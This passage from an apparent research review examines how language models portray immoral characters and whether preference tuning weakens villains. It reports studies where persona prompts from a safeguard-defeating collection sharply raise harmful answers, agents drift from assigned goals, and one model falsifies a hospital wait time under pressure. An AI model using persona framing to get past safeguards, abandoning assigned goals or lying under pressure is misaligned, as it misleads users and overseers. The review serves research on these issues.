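where p is again the share of personas that choose each option. If half the personas answer 2 and half answer 4, E is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. It ranges from 1, when all personas agree, to 5, when they use every option equally. These are the averages over all questions:

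| Model | Personality questionnaire | Moral judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B | 3.58 | 3.21 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 2.86 |

In seven of the eight models, the personas were more alike in their moral judgements than in their personality answers. With Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same verdict on 17 of the disputes. The eighth model, CoSER-Llama-8B, was an exception. It was trained on characters from novels, and it chose the middle option for 84% of its personality answers.

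This comparison favours personality, because the profile stated each persona's extraversion, which the questionnaire then measured, but did not indicate whom the persona would blame in a family quarrel. The prompt for the moral test also told the persona to judge as an impartial observer, which may have encouraged the model to set aside the persona's own outlook. The near-unanimity still looks unrealistic, because the disputes came from a set chosen because people strongly disagreed about them.

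Little of the greater variety reflected the personas' politics, as political ideology explained only 0.2% to 0.5% of the variance in moral judgements. Sorting the personas into four groups at random would explain about 0.26% on average (3 divided by 1,143), so ideology had almost no effect. By contrast, seven of the eight models followed the assigned personality levels closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 between those levels and the questionnaire scores.

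An earlier study of the same 131 disputes seems to contradict this. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and Big Five traits. They found that ideology and personality influenced moral judgement the most. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the person telling the story most, and libertarian left-wing personas blamed them least. Agreeable and open personas tended to blame that person less, while conscientious ones blamed them more. Social class had no significant effect on blame.

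The two results are compatible because, with hundreds of personas judging the same disputes, a small difference between group averages can be statistically significant even though it explains almost none of the variation. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models. In GPT-4o, the average for every persona group stayed on the same side of the scale, so ideology changed how much the personas blamed the storyteller but not whom they blamed overall.

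When Liu and colleagues scored the personas on moral foundations, conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones gave more to care and fairness, as expected. A model can thus represent what a conservative values even if those values change few of its verdicts. Personality traits also affected the verdicts, so it is hard to separate traits from values in these tests.

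*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) compared political and personality personas in freer writing. The political personas were economically left or right and socially libertarian or authoritarian. Five models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted in character. GPT-4o labelled everything except the surveys, which had their own scoring keys.

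The researchers measured consistency with entropy, where lower scores are better. A score of 0 means the persona received the same label every time, and 1 means the labels were evenly split.

| Model | Personality personas | Political personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.40 |

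Political personas were less consistent in every model, though only barely in Llama-3.1 8B. Reusens and colleagues attribute much of this to tasks that gave politics little chance to come up. The chat questions included "What do you like to do in your free time?", and the scoring counted a neutral answer as inconsistent. A libertarian can talk about gardening without mentioning politics and still be in character, whereas sociability can show in almost any reply.

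Among the personality personas, the antagonistic and careless ones were again harder to express consistently. So this study shows both difficulties on a small scale, without any villains: political values appear less reliably than traits, and undesirable traits less reliably than desirable ones.

### Choosing what the character would do

Language models express ordinary values much better when the prompt names the value and the situation calls for it. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offers four possible actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values.

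The researchers first told four models to pick the action that best fitted a given value. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who strongly endorses that value. Accuracy fell in all four models. It fell most in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 points on average and by 6.6 points for the value of achievement, so average accuracy across the four models must have stayed at about 85% or higher.

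Huang and colleagues call the drop "role-play resistance", but it is small, and realistic role-play can explain it. A person who values achievement may still turn down a promotion to look after a sick parent, so a model that plays such a person realistically will sometimes choose differently from one that simply matches actions to values. The researchers also report drops of up to 10% on questions that a model had answered correctly the first time. That figure exaggerates the effect, because a model that makes occasional random mistakes will always look worse when it repeats only the questions it got right.

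The high scores suggest that models don't have difficulty with values in general. They also exceed the best score on HEART-Bench, even with the personality profile visible. The two tests differ too much to show that values are easier than traits, but they give no sign that values are harder in this format.

Models scored lower on a yes-or-no test of character decisions. *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) introduced RPEval, in which volunteers decided how invented characters would respond to a short message. The researchers kept only the questions on which more than 70% of the volunteers agreed. GPT-4o matched the majority in 71.4% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 73.9% and the very small Llama-3.2-1B in 29.6%. Llama's score is below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give a clear yes or no.

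RPEval asks about both moral alignment and decision-making, but El Boudouri and colleagues combine the two into one score. One decision-making question asks whether an elf warrior who trained as a smith would take a job making enchanted weapons. The moral questions include a detective who plants evidence to advance his career. Separate scores might have shown whether models understand the smith's ambitions better than the detective's morals. The benchmark also leaves out personality traits because the researchers thought testing them would require longer conversations.

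### Values stated and values acted on

Models' actions also differ from their stated values when they have no assigned persona, so part of any mismatch in role-play may not come from the persona. Huang and colleagues compared ten models' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire with the actions they chose without an assigned value. The average correlation between stated and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests, so people normally show this gap too, and the models' gap was only a little wider. Models' descriptions of their personality traits also predict their behaviour poorly, so the gap isn't limited to values.

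A model may discuss a value in its reasoning and then leave it out of its reply. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had GPT-4o reason in four steps before advising people on personal dilemmas. Achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism were kept more often. None of these values is immoral, but the omitted ones are more self-interested. This resembles the drop that Yi and colleagues found between well-meaning and selfish characters.

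The resemblance is only suggestive, because GPT-4o was giving advice, not playing a character. A good adviser may consider a client's ambition and then decide it doesn't matter in this case. But if the same thing happened in role-play, much of an ambitious but decent character's ambition could appear in the model's private reasoning and be missing from the character's lines.

Models don't always err on the side of virtue. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson asked models what a person should do in a difficult situation, then put the models in that person's place. One scenario concerns Dana, a hospital administrator whose job depends on reporting an average emergency-room wait under 30 minutes, when the true average is 38. OLMo-3-7B judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it acted as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

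The same model acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Llama-3.1-8B also showed this gap between judgement and action, but three other models showed no detectable gap. Part of the reason may be that the models reasoned before giving a judgement but had to act at once. When they reasoned before acting, both affected models moved back towards what they had judged right. The prompts didn't describe Dana's principles, so this isn't a direct test of role-play. But it raises the possibility that a model will make an honest character lie under pressure, which would be a failure to portray values that doesn't involve an immoral profile.

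### Pursuing a goal over many steps

There is very little evidence on goals. The most relevant studies test AI agents, simulated customers and players of simple games, but none scores both a harmless goal and a personality trait in the same performance.

Stating a goal is much easier than pursuing one. A model playing Watson can say in one sentence that he wants to keep Holmes safe. To pursue that goal through a story, it has to notice each danger, choose a response that helps and remember what Watson has already done. The right action also varies by scene, since Watson may have to speak up in one and keep quiet in the next.

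A single lapse can also matter more for a goal than for a personality trait. Suppose a model acts in line with its character's goal 98% of the time, independently at each step. Its chance of getting through 30 steps without a lapse is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If the character is talkative, one quiet line in 30 hardly matters. But if Watson is trying to protect Holmes and once tells the murderer where Holmes is hiding, he may fail whatever he does in the other 29 steps. A model can also fail at a goal because it plans poorly, which reflects its ability rather than its faithfulness to the character.

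Language models can fail to follow even innocent goals. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) examines models that play customers with specific goals, for example at an airline or a shop, so that developers can test automated assistants. It identifies five kinds of failure to follow those goals in 52 randomly chosen conversations. The models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the task involved nothing immoral that safety tuning would discourage.

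Larger models can keep a goal for much longer. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal when it meets competing goals or has spent time on an intermediate one. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure. In the main test, the agent had to manage a simulated investment fund for either profit or low emissions.

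Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. At each step, they calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / T,

where G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T the total. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. A fully faithful agent scores 0, and an agent that has switched goals completely scores 1.

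The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages that urged them to care about emissions. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near 0 for 30 steps. This counts against the idea that models can hold only virtuous goals, because profit was the less virtuous of the two. But an agent that follows its instructions isn't necessarily portraying a character, and the prompt stated the goal far more explicitly than most character profiles do.

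The models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, then gave its full record to another model, which ran the fund for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

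In another test, the agents had to pursue low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. When newer models inherited GPT-4o-mini's record of this task, most of them recognised that the goal had changed. They put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they already held. These agents would have seemed faithful to the new goal if they had only been asked about it, but their investments showed that they weren't.

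Role-play carries a similar risk, because a model continues from a transcript of its own earlier lines. If Watson acts out of character in one scene, the model may treat that behavior as part of his character. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this by switching an agent's assigned goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B usually kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models were much better at adopting the new goal.

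Games make characters' aims compete, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play 20 personas over 15 rounds against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, each player chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get 3 points each, and if both steal, they get 1 each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

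Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The self-interested personas, including a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain, stole more than the kindly ones but still cooperated most of the time. The models may have softened these characters, but the cooperation alone doesn't establish that.

However, cooperation can be the selfish choice in a repeated game. Suppose the partner splits in the first round and then copies whatever the persona did in the previous round. Over 15 rounds, a persona that always splits earns 45 points, while one that always steals earns 5 + 14 × 1, or 19. If the partner always splits, stealing every time earns 75 points and splitting every time earns 45. The partner in this study had no fixed strategy, so the rate of cooperation alone can't establish whether the salesman cooperated out of self-interest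 or had stopped being self-interested. Results also differed greatly between models, and two of them cooperated almost regardless of persona.

Even a test that scores goals separately may not measure how faithfully a model pursues them. *SocialVeil* (2026), which tests how AI agents cope with communication problems, rates goal completion from 0 to 10 by how far the agent achieved its social goals. A separate believability score covers the character's personality and values together, along with faults such as excessive politeness. A shopkeeper who haggles hard but loses the sale has pursued his goal faithfully, but he would score low on goal completion.

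## What safety tuning and helpfulness training change

Preference tuning can make a model play immoral characters less faithfully. The best evidence comes from one model, Olmo-3.1-32B. After preference tuning, its villains matched their profiles less closely, while its heroes changed little. It isn't clear whether safety tuning or helpfulness training was responsible, though some of the indirect evidence suggests it was helpfulness training.

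### How everyday training could change fiction

DPO raises the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one in each training pair. Its formula includes the logarithm of the change in those odds, so a value of log 4 means they are four times as high as before DPO training.

The pairs can affect Moriarty even if none of them include villains. A model uses the same weights to write emails and fiction, so a preference for courtesy that it learns from emails can carry over into his lines. Suppose that, given his profile, the starting model is six times as likely to write him a menacing line as a courteous one. If tuning makes the odds of courtesy four times as high in every context, a menacing line becomes only 1.5 times as likely as a courteous one. The chance that any one line is menacing falls from 86% to 60%, and the chance that he stays menacing for six lines falls from 40% to 5%. These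 numbers are invented, but they show how a modest preference for courtesy could keep him from staying menacing for a whole scene.

Safety tuning would mainly affect lines that resemble harmful output. A model that learns to refuse requests for poison recipes may also learn to avoid characters who talk about poisoning people, even when those characters reveal nothing that would help someone do it.

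Helpfulness training would affect different lines of dialogue from safety tuning. If Watson asks where Holmes is, Moriarty might keep quiet, lie or ask what the answer is worth. An assistant would tell Watson and perhaps offer directions. Keeping quiet isn't dangerous, but raters seldom prefer an answer that withholds information out of self-interest. Helpfulness training could therefore soften selfish characters, as well as cold but decent ones, such as a curt surgeon or Holmes when a client bores him.

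### One model at three stages of training

The developers of Olmo-3.1-32B publish copies of it from several stages of training. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun and colleagues ran their scene test on three of them: the copy saved after SFT, the copy saved after DPO, and the final model, which had also gone through RLVR. They counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were immoral, and as moral otherwise.

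| Measure | SFT, moral | SFT, immoral | DPO, moral | DPO, immoral | Final, moral | Final, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character Fidelity | 15.88 | 13.44 | 16.67 | 7.01 | 15.24 | 7.58 |
| Anthropomorphism | 10.78 | 6.02 | 13.53 | 6.32 | 15.47 | 10.56 |
| Storyline Quality | 32.45 | 26.66 | 46.08 | 39.95 | 49.71 | 42.72 |
| Average | 19.70 | 15.37 | 25.42 | 17.79 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

Between SFT and DPO, Character Fidelity fell by 6.43 points in immoral scenes and rose by 0.79 in moral ones. The difference between these changes is

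(7.01 − 13.44) − (16.67 − 15.88) = −7.22.

This is better evidence about training than any comparison between different models, because the two copies share the same pretraining and SFT and were given the same test. Crime scenes may be harder to play than friendly ones, but they were just as hard before DPO, so their difficulty alone can't explain why the gap widened.

The 6.43-point change is small. Under the CoSER scoring formula, it corresponds to about 1.3 points of severity, or roughly one more minor flaw in a scene whose flaws already totaled more than 20 severity points. Scores can't fall below zero, however, which may hide part of the change. Jun and colleagues report that the gap in Character Fidelity was statistically significant after DPO but not before. They don't report a test of whether the change in the gap was significant.

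The other measures show a different pattern. The gap in Storyline Quality rose only slightly, from 5.79 to 6.13 points. The gap in Anthropomorphism widened from 4.76 to 7.21 but fell back to 4.91 in the final model. Jun and colleagues give the average gap as 4.53 after SFT, 7.63 after DPO and 6.53 in the final model, although the first figure should be 4.33 based on their own scores. About two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before preference tuning. SFT, pretraining or the scenes themselves may have caused that part.

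Immoral scenes also improved overall at each stage, from 15.37 to 17.79 and then 20.28, mainly because their storylines got better. Training seems to have led Olmo to write better stories, but with villains that matched their profiles less closely.

The last training stage did little to restore fidelity in immoral scenes, which rose by only 0.57 points. The gap between moral and immoral scenes narrowed from 9.66 to 7.66 points, mostly because fidelity in moral scenes fell by 1.43 points. Jun and colleagues tested only the Olmo family this way, so the same stages might have different effects in models with other training data.

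### What the preference data contained

Jun and colleagues suggest that DPO weakened the villains because it favours helpful or benign answers. The Olmo data only partly fit that description. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, about a tenth of the DPO prompts (26,671) came from safety collections. The rest covered programming, mathematics, science, general chat and other tasks.

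The fidelity gap was still small after SFT, even though SFT used 110,295 safety prompts, four times as many as DPO. This suggests that safety examples may not have made the villain portrayals less faithful. However, they made up only about 5% of SFT's much larger dataset, and DPO may have a stronger effect per example because it pushes the model away from rejected answers as well as towards chosen ones.

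The developers' own benchmarks allow a rough comparison. In AlpacaEval, an automatic judge compares a model's chat answers with a reference model's. The safety score combines several tests.

| Stage | Gap in Character Fidelity | AlpacaEval | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.44 | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| DPO | 9.66 | 69.7 | 88.9 |
| Final | 7.66 | 59.8 | 89.5 |

The gap rose and fell with the chat score and moved in the opposite direction from the safety score. We would expect this if training a model to be a better assistant made it worse at playing villains. But three data points are very few, and the safety score doesn't measure how a model handles fiction. A model could become slightly less strict with real requests while also becoming less likely to portray fictional crimes.

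Some of the preference data did not specifically target safety or helpfulness. The Olmo team uses a method it calls delta learning, which pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. For the reasoning version of Olmo, the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. For the chat version, the team built on this method by adding pairs picked by a GPT judge, conversations with several turns, and measures to keep answers short.

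Training on a pair like this mostly rewards competence, but also the stronger model's manner. The Qwen3 models that Jun and colleagues tested were themselves less faithful to villains than to heroes. If the chosen answers used to train the chat version also came from a Qwen model, Olmo may have picked up part of this weakness from them.

Preference tuning may have affected fiction directly. The largest source of chat prompts was WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which supplied 302,406 prompts for SFT and 30,248 for DPO. The Olmo team notes that WildChat contains a lot of role-play. When they prepared reinforcement-learning data for the reasoning version, they found one character, Natsuki, 1,284 times in 57,819 samples, and limited each character to ten. Nobody has reported whether the chosen answers in Olmo's role-play pairs were kinder than the rejected ones. The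 data are public, so this would be fairly easy to check.

### What base models can show

Jun and colleagues didn't test base Olmo, the model before any SFT. If it already played villains worse than heroes, later training couldn't be the whole cause of the gap. But the results would be hard to interpret, because base models follow instructions poorly.

A base model might fail to portray Moriarty simply because it doesn't treat the profile as a part to play. Shin and colleagues encountered this problem in their study of personality personas. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 for the share of sentences that matched the persona, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.65 and was more consistent, both within one text and between repeated attempts. Training after pretraining therefore helps a model portray personality, at least when a prompt describes the persona.

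Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, largely avoided this problem by measuring probabilities instead of generated text. They gathered transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and calculated how much probability each model gave to what people actually did. The score for each response is

−log p(response | transcript so far).

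Lower scores are better: a model that gives the response a probability of 1/2 scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1/4 scores 1.39. In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, base models predicted people better than the versions trained further in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The difference has grown over time, from 0.02 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

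The loss appeared in every area of psychology tested. It was largest in language and reasoning experiments, which have little to do with immorality. Even training models to process images made their predictions slightly worse. So training can make a model worse at imitating people for reasons unrelated to safety. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur, a model trained on data from earlier experiments, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than it did before that training. Further training can therefore help if it aims at imitation.

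These results concern ordinary participants rather than characters, and telling the models a participant's age, nationality or questionnaire results hardly improved the predictions. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) similarly reports that, in every model family tested, instruction-tuned models predicted human dialogue on Reddit less well than base models of the same size. The paper attributes this to later training, which it says fixes the model's identity as a "helpful agent". But almost any training on text unlike Reddit would make a model worse at predicting Reddit, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training a model to be helpful.

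Training meant to improve role-play can also lower fidelity. Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on characters, and in one pair the rank correlation between assigned and measured personality fell from 0.92 to 0.80. A decline after training is therefore not enough to show that safety data caused it.

### The villain ranking

Yi and colleagues draw their evidence about safety tuning from a ranking of 18 models by how well they play villains. They compare it with Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. These are ten of the entries:

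| Model | Villain rank | Villain score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 2.96 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 2 | 2.82 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 2.56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 12 | 2.54 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 2.54 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning | 14 | 2.53 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 | 2.48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 2.41 | 36 |
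| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 2.33 | 10 |

The ranking strongly supports the paper's conclusion that skill at general chat doesn't predict skill at playing villains. Across all 18 entries, the correlation between the villain score and the Arena score is about 0.04.

Yi and colleagues also conclude that strong safety tuning hurts portrayals of villains, because the Claude models have a reputation for strong safety tuning and rank between 10th and 16th. But only 0.08 points separate 10th place from 16th, and a single minor flaw lowers a score by at least 0.5. Grok 4 ranks in the same range as the Claude models, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 rank below them all. The researchers didn't measure how much safety tuning any of these models had received.

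Even an accurate measure of safety tuning wouldn't show that it causes the differences in how well models play villains. Developers also differ in their pretraining text, model size, fine-tuning data and preferred prose style, any of which could affect how a model plays a villain. The 18 entries are also far from independent, since four are Claude models and four are DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek entries range from 2.41 to 2.82, about two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst models.

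A model can also rank low because it is a weak role-player in general, so the drop in its score from heroes to villains is more informative than its rank. Between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.48 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 0.45, close to the average drop of 0.43. Scores for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max fell more.

The drop from egoists to villains fits the safety explanation better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.37 on flawed-but-good characters, the highest of any model, and an implied 2.89 on egoists. It then lost another 0.33 points on villains, compared with an average loss of 0.09. Strict safety tuning is a plausible cause, but one model's scores can't establish that. Ranks can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth on villains because it started from a high score, even though it lost 0.67 points between paragons and villains, more than the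 average of 0.59.

### Are villains too rare in the training text?

Models might play villains badly because they were trained on few examples. Villains make up 2.6% of portrayals in the novels that Yi and colleagues used. If they are as rare in fiction generally, pretraining data contains far more heroes than villains.

Rarity doesn't explain the scores at the other moral levels. Egoists are slightly more common than paragons (27.5% of the portrayals versus 23.6%), but models play them much worse. Flawed-but-good characters are the most common, at 46.3%, but score slightly below paragons. Rarity could still explain the small drop from egoists to villains.

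The comparison between training stages also suggests that rarity in the pretraining data doesn't fully explain low fidelity to immoral characters. Olmo's fidelity to these characters fell after DPO, which didn't change the pretraining data.

However, selfish and malicious speakers may be scarce in the later training data even if they are common in novels. An SFT set consists largely of good answers to requests, and these rarely come from someone who wants to cheat the person asking. Tang and colleagues' experiment supports this version of the explanation, since a model scored better on most role-play measures as its fine-tuning data included more villains. A shortage of examples can make a model worse at playing villains even if safety tuning never penalises them. Developers could address the shortage by adding well-written villains to the SFT data, without changing how the model responds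 to dangerous requests.

### The pull of the assistant default

Personas can fade in conversations that contain nothing immoral. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, for more than 100 rounds. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers asked each model the same test questions at ten conversation lengths, starting from zero rounds.

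The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and did so faster when the user was asking for help. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the character's personality towards the scores of the same model without a persona. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that distinguished the character from the model without a persona, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston and "As an AI" for the model without a persona. The software found 41.27% fewer of these patterns by the end (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%). Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted.

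Recipes and travel plans shouldn't trigger safety tuning, so the faster decline is consistent with an effect of helpfulness training. A request for a recipe prompts the model to act as an assistant, and each assistant-like answer then serves as an example for the next. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that the persona description loses influence as the conversation grows. That would explain why characters faded in interviews too. The two causes can work together, since dilution weakens the persona and helpfulness training helps determine what replaces it.

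Models with a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful questions than models without one, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on and their helpful manner returned. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but refused the same request after 102 rounds. The drift therefore doesn't separate helpfulness from safety in general, although it can start without immoral content. It also isn't specific to values, because personality traits drifted too.

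Some assistant habits override a persona as early as the first answer. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is playing a six-year-old and, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. In one of the paper's tests, models played students who were good or bad at mathematics and answered school-level problems.

| Model | Correct as a strong student | Correct as a weak student |
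|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83.5% | 43.0% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 89.0% | 19.0% |

The Qwen models' performance hardly changed when they played the weak student. Being bad at mathematics harms nobody, so safety tuning is an unlikely cause. The researchers also told models to act as specialists, such as a medical assistant, and to refuse questions on other subjects. Llama-3.1 8B refused only 18% of the off-topic questions, and 1% when the questions were deliberately misleading.

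Olmo's results don't fit well with a simple helpfulness explanation. It played the weak student convincingly, so the habit of giving correct answers evidently doesn't prevent it from playing someone who gets them wrong. Its villains are still far from faithful, which may be due to a narrower habit, such as being kind or frank, or to safety tuning after all. Dong and colleagues tested only the instruction-tuned version, so their results don't show whether DPO changed Olmo's portrayal of the student.

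### How villainous is the opposite of an assistant?

If safety tuning were the main influence on role-play, one might expect evil characters to be the ones least like the assistant default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default with other characters inside three models. They had each model play 275 roles, answering the same 240 questions, and averaged its activations for each role. They then calculated

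assistant axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all the roles).

This gives a direction in the model's internal activity, and the researchers can measure how far along it any answer lies. The direction closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts, bards and hermits lie near the other.

In Gemma and Llama, the roles least like the assistant include the narcissist and the zealot, but also the fool and the hoarder. In Qwen, they include the poet, the pirate and the comedian. The least similar traits include "flippant", "irreverent" and "petty". An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon leads to more harmful answers. The main contrast seems to be between sober, useful people and everyone else, so a kind but silly character may be as far from the assistant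 as a dishonest one.

Part of this contrast exists before any assistant training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant's end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and more often mentioned friendly, kind and helpful traits. Later training appears to select a kind of person the model already learned from its pretraining text and add details, such as being an AI. Helpfulness training could therefore strengthen a character who is already far from most villains, without needing to suppress them one by one.

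Models can also revert to the default assistant persona in roles that involve nothing dangerous or immoral. When Qwen 3 32B was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a laboratory in China had developed it. After researchers shifted its activations slightly away from the assistant persona, it said it came from São Paulo.

The topic of conversation also moves models along the axis. Coding and writing tasks kept them near the assistant end, while talk of emotional troubles or the model's own nature drew them away. This fits the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that models lost character faster when users asked for practical help. It also suggests that an interview full of practical questions may underestimate how well a model can play the same character in an emotional scene.

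### Does the trouble with egoists point to helpfulness?

Yi and colleagues found the largest drop in scores between flawed heroes and egoists, which led them to suspect that helpfulness training was responsible. If safety tuning were the main cause, the largest drop should have come at the step to outright villains.

But many of the egoists in the test are worse than self-centred. Of the 200, 135 have the trait "manipulative", 100 are "selfish" and 41 are "cruel". Among the villains, 154 are manipulative, so the two groups differ little in that trait. Developers train models to be honest as well as safe and helpful, and a reluctance to deceive could lower both groups' scores. A fairer test of helpfulness would use egoists who neither deceive nor hurt people, such as a miser who won't lend his umbrella or an actor who talks only about himself.

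Other evidence suggests that a persona can often override safety tuning. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model to play someone likely to comply with a harmful request, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the requests without such a prompt, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. These prompts came from a collection designed to defeat safeguards, so an ordinary character profile may have less effect. A harmful answer also needn't be a faithful portrayal. Still, these models would explain sabotage in the voice of an extremist, so safety tuning alone doesn't stop them from playing villains.

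These results suggest that helpfulness training is a more likely explanation than safety tuning for why models portray egoists weakly, but safety tuning may add to their difficulty with villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's extra loss on villains would be consistent with this. None of the studies varied one kind of training while holding the other fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

### An experiment that would separate the two

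Researchers could test the guess by repeating Olmo's preference tuning with different data. They would train four versions of the same SFT model, each for the same number of steps and on the same number of preference pairs. The first version would get only safety pairs, the second only pairs in which the chosen answer is more helpful, and the third half of each. The fourth would get pairs about mathematics and programming, to show what DPO changes when the data teaches neither safety nor helpfulness. Each data set could practically be about as large as Olmo's set of 26,671 safety prompts.

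A refusal in a safety pair may be politer than the answer it replaces, and a helpful answer is usually harmless too, so the safety and helpfulness data sets could train a model to behave in much the same way. To avoid this, the researchers would have to match the safety pairs for warmth and length, and choose helpfulness pairs in which both answers are equally harmless.

The characters should also separate harm from unhelpfulness. A useful cast would have four types:

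| | Warm and forthcoming | Cold and withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aims | A kindly country doctor | A miserly collector who guards his stamps |
| Harmful aims | A charming poisoner | Moriarty |

If safety tuning makes the portrayals worse, the first version should play the poisoner and Moriarty worse than the SFT copy does, but play the collector equally well. If helpfulness training is the cause, the second version should play the collector and Moriarty worse, but not the poisoner, because an assistant can easily supply the poisoner's charm. The critic would have to score aims and manner separately, because a model might keep the poisoner's charm but leave out the murders.

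Rewriting profiles could produce matched characters, but in the existing rewrites, the villains were evidently harder to play than ordinary ones. Jun and colleagues turned moral characters into immoral ones by rewriting every field except personal details such as name and age. Qwen3-235B's scene score fell from 38.06 to 15.89, far below its 29.66 for characters who were originally immoral. Turning immoral characters into moral ones raised its score by only 3.47. Perhaps the rewritten villains were harder to play because the prompt asked for cruelty in each field separately. Comparing the same rewritten profile across all versions of a model would largely cancel out this difficulty.

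Researchers could include the base model in the comparison by using Binz and colleagues' method. Each copy of Olmo would read a scene from a novel rather than act it out, and the researchers would calculate the probability it assigns to the villain's next line as the author wrote it. They would do the same for the heroes of the same book, since later training may weaken a model's memory of novels in general. If the villains' lines lost more probability than the heroes' lines at SFT, training could explain the gap that Jun and colleagues found before DPO. If both lost the same amount, the difficulty of the scenes would be the more likely cause.

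## Whether the values are missing from the model or held back

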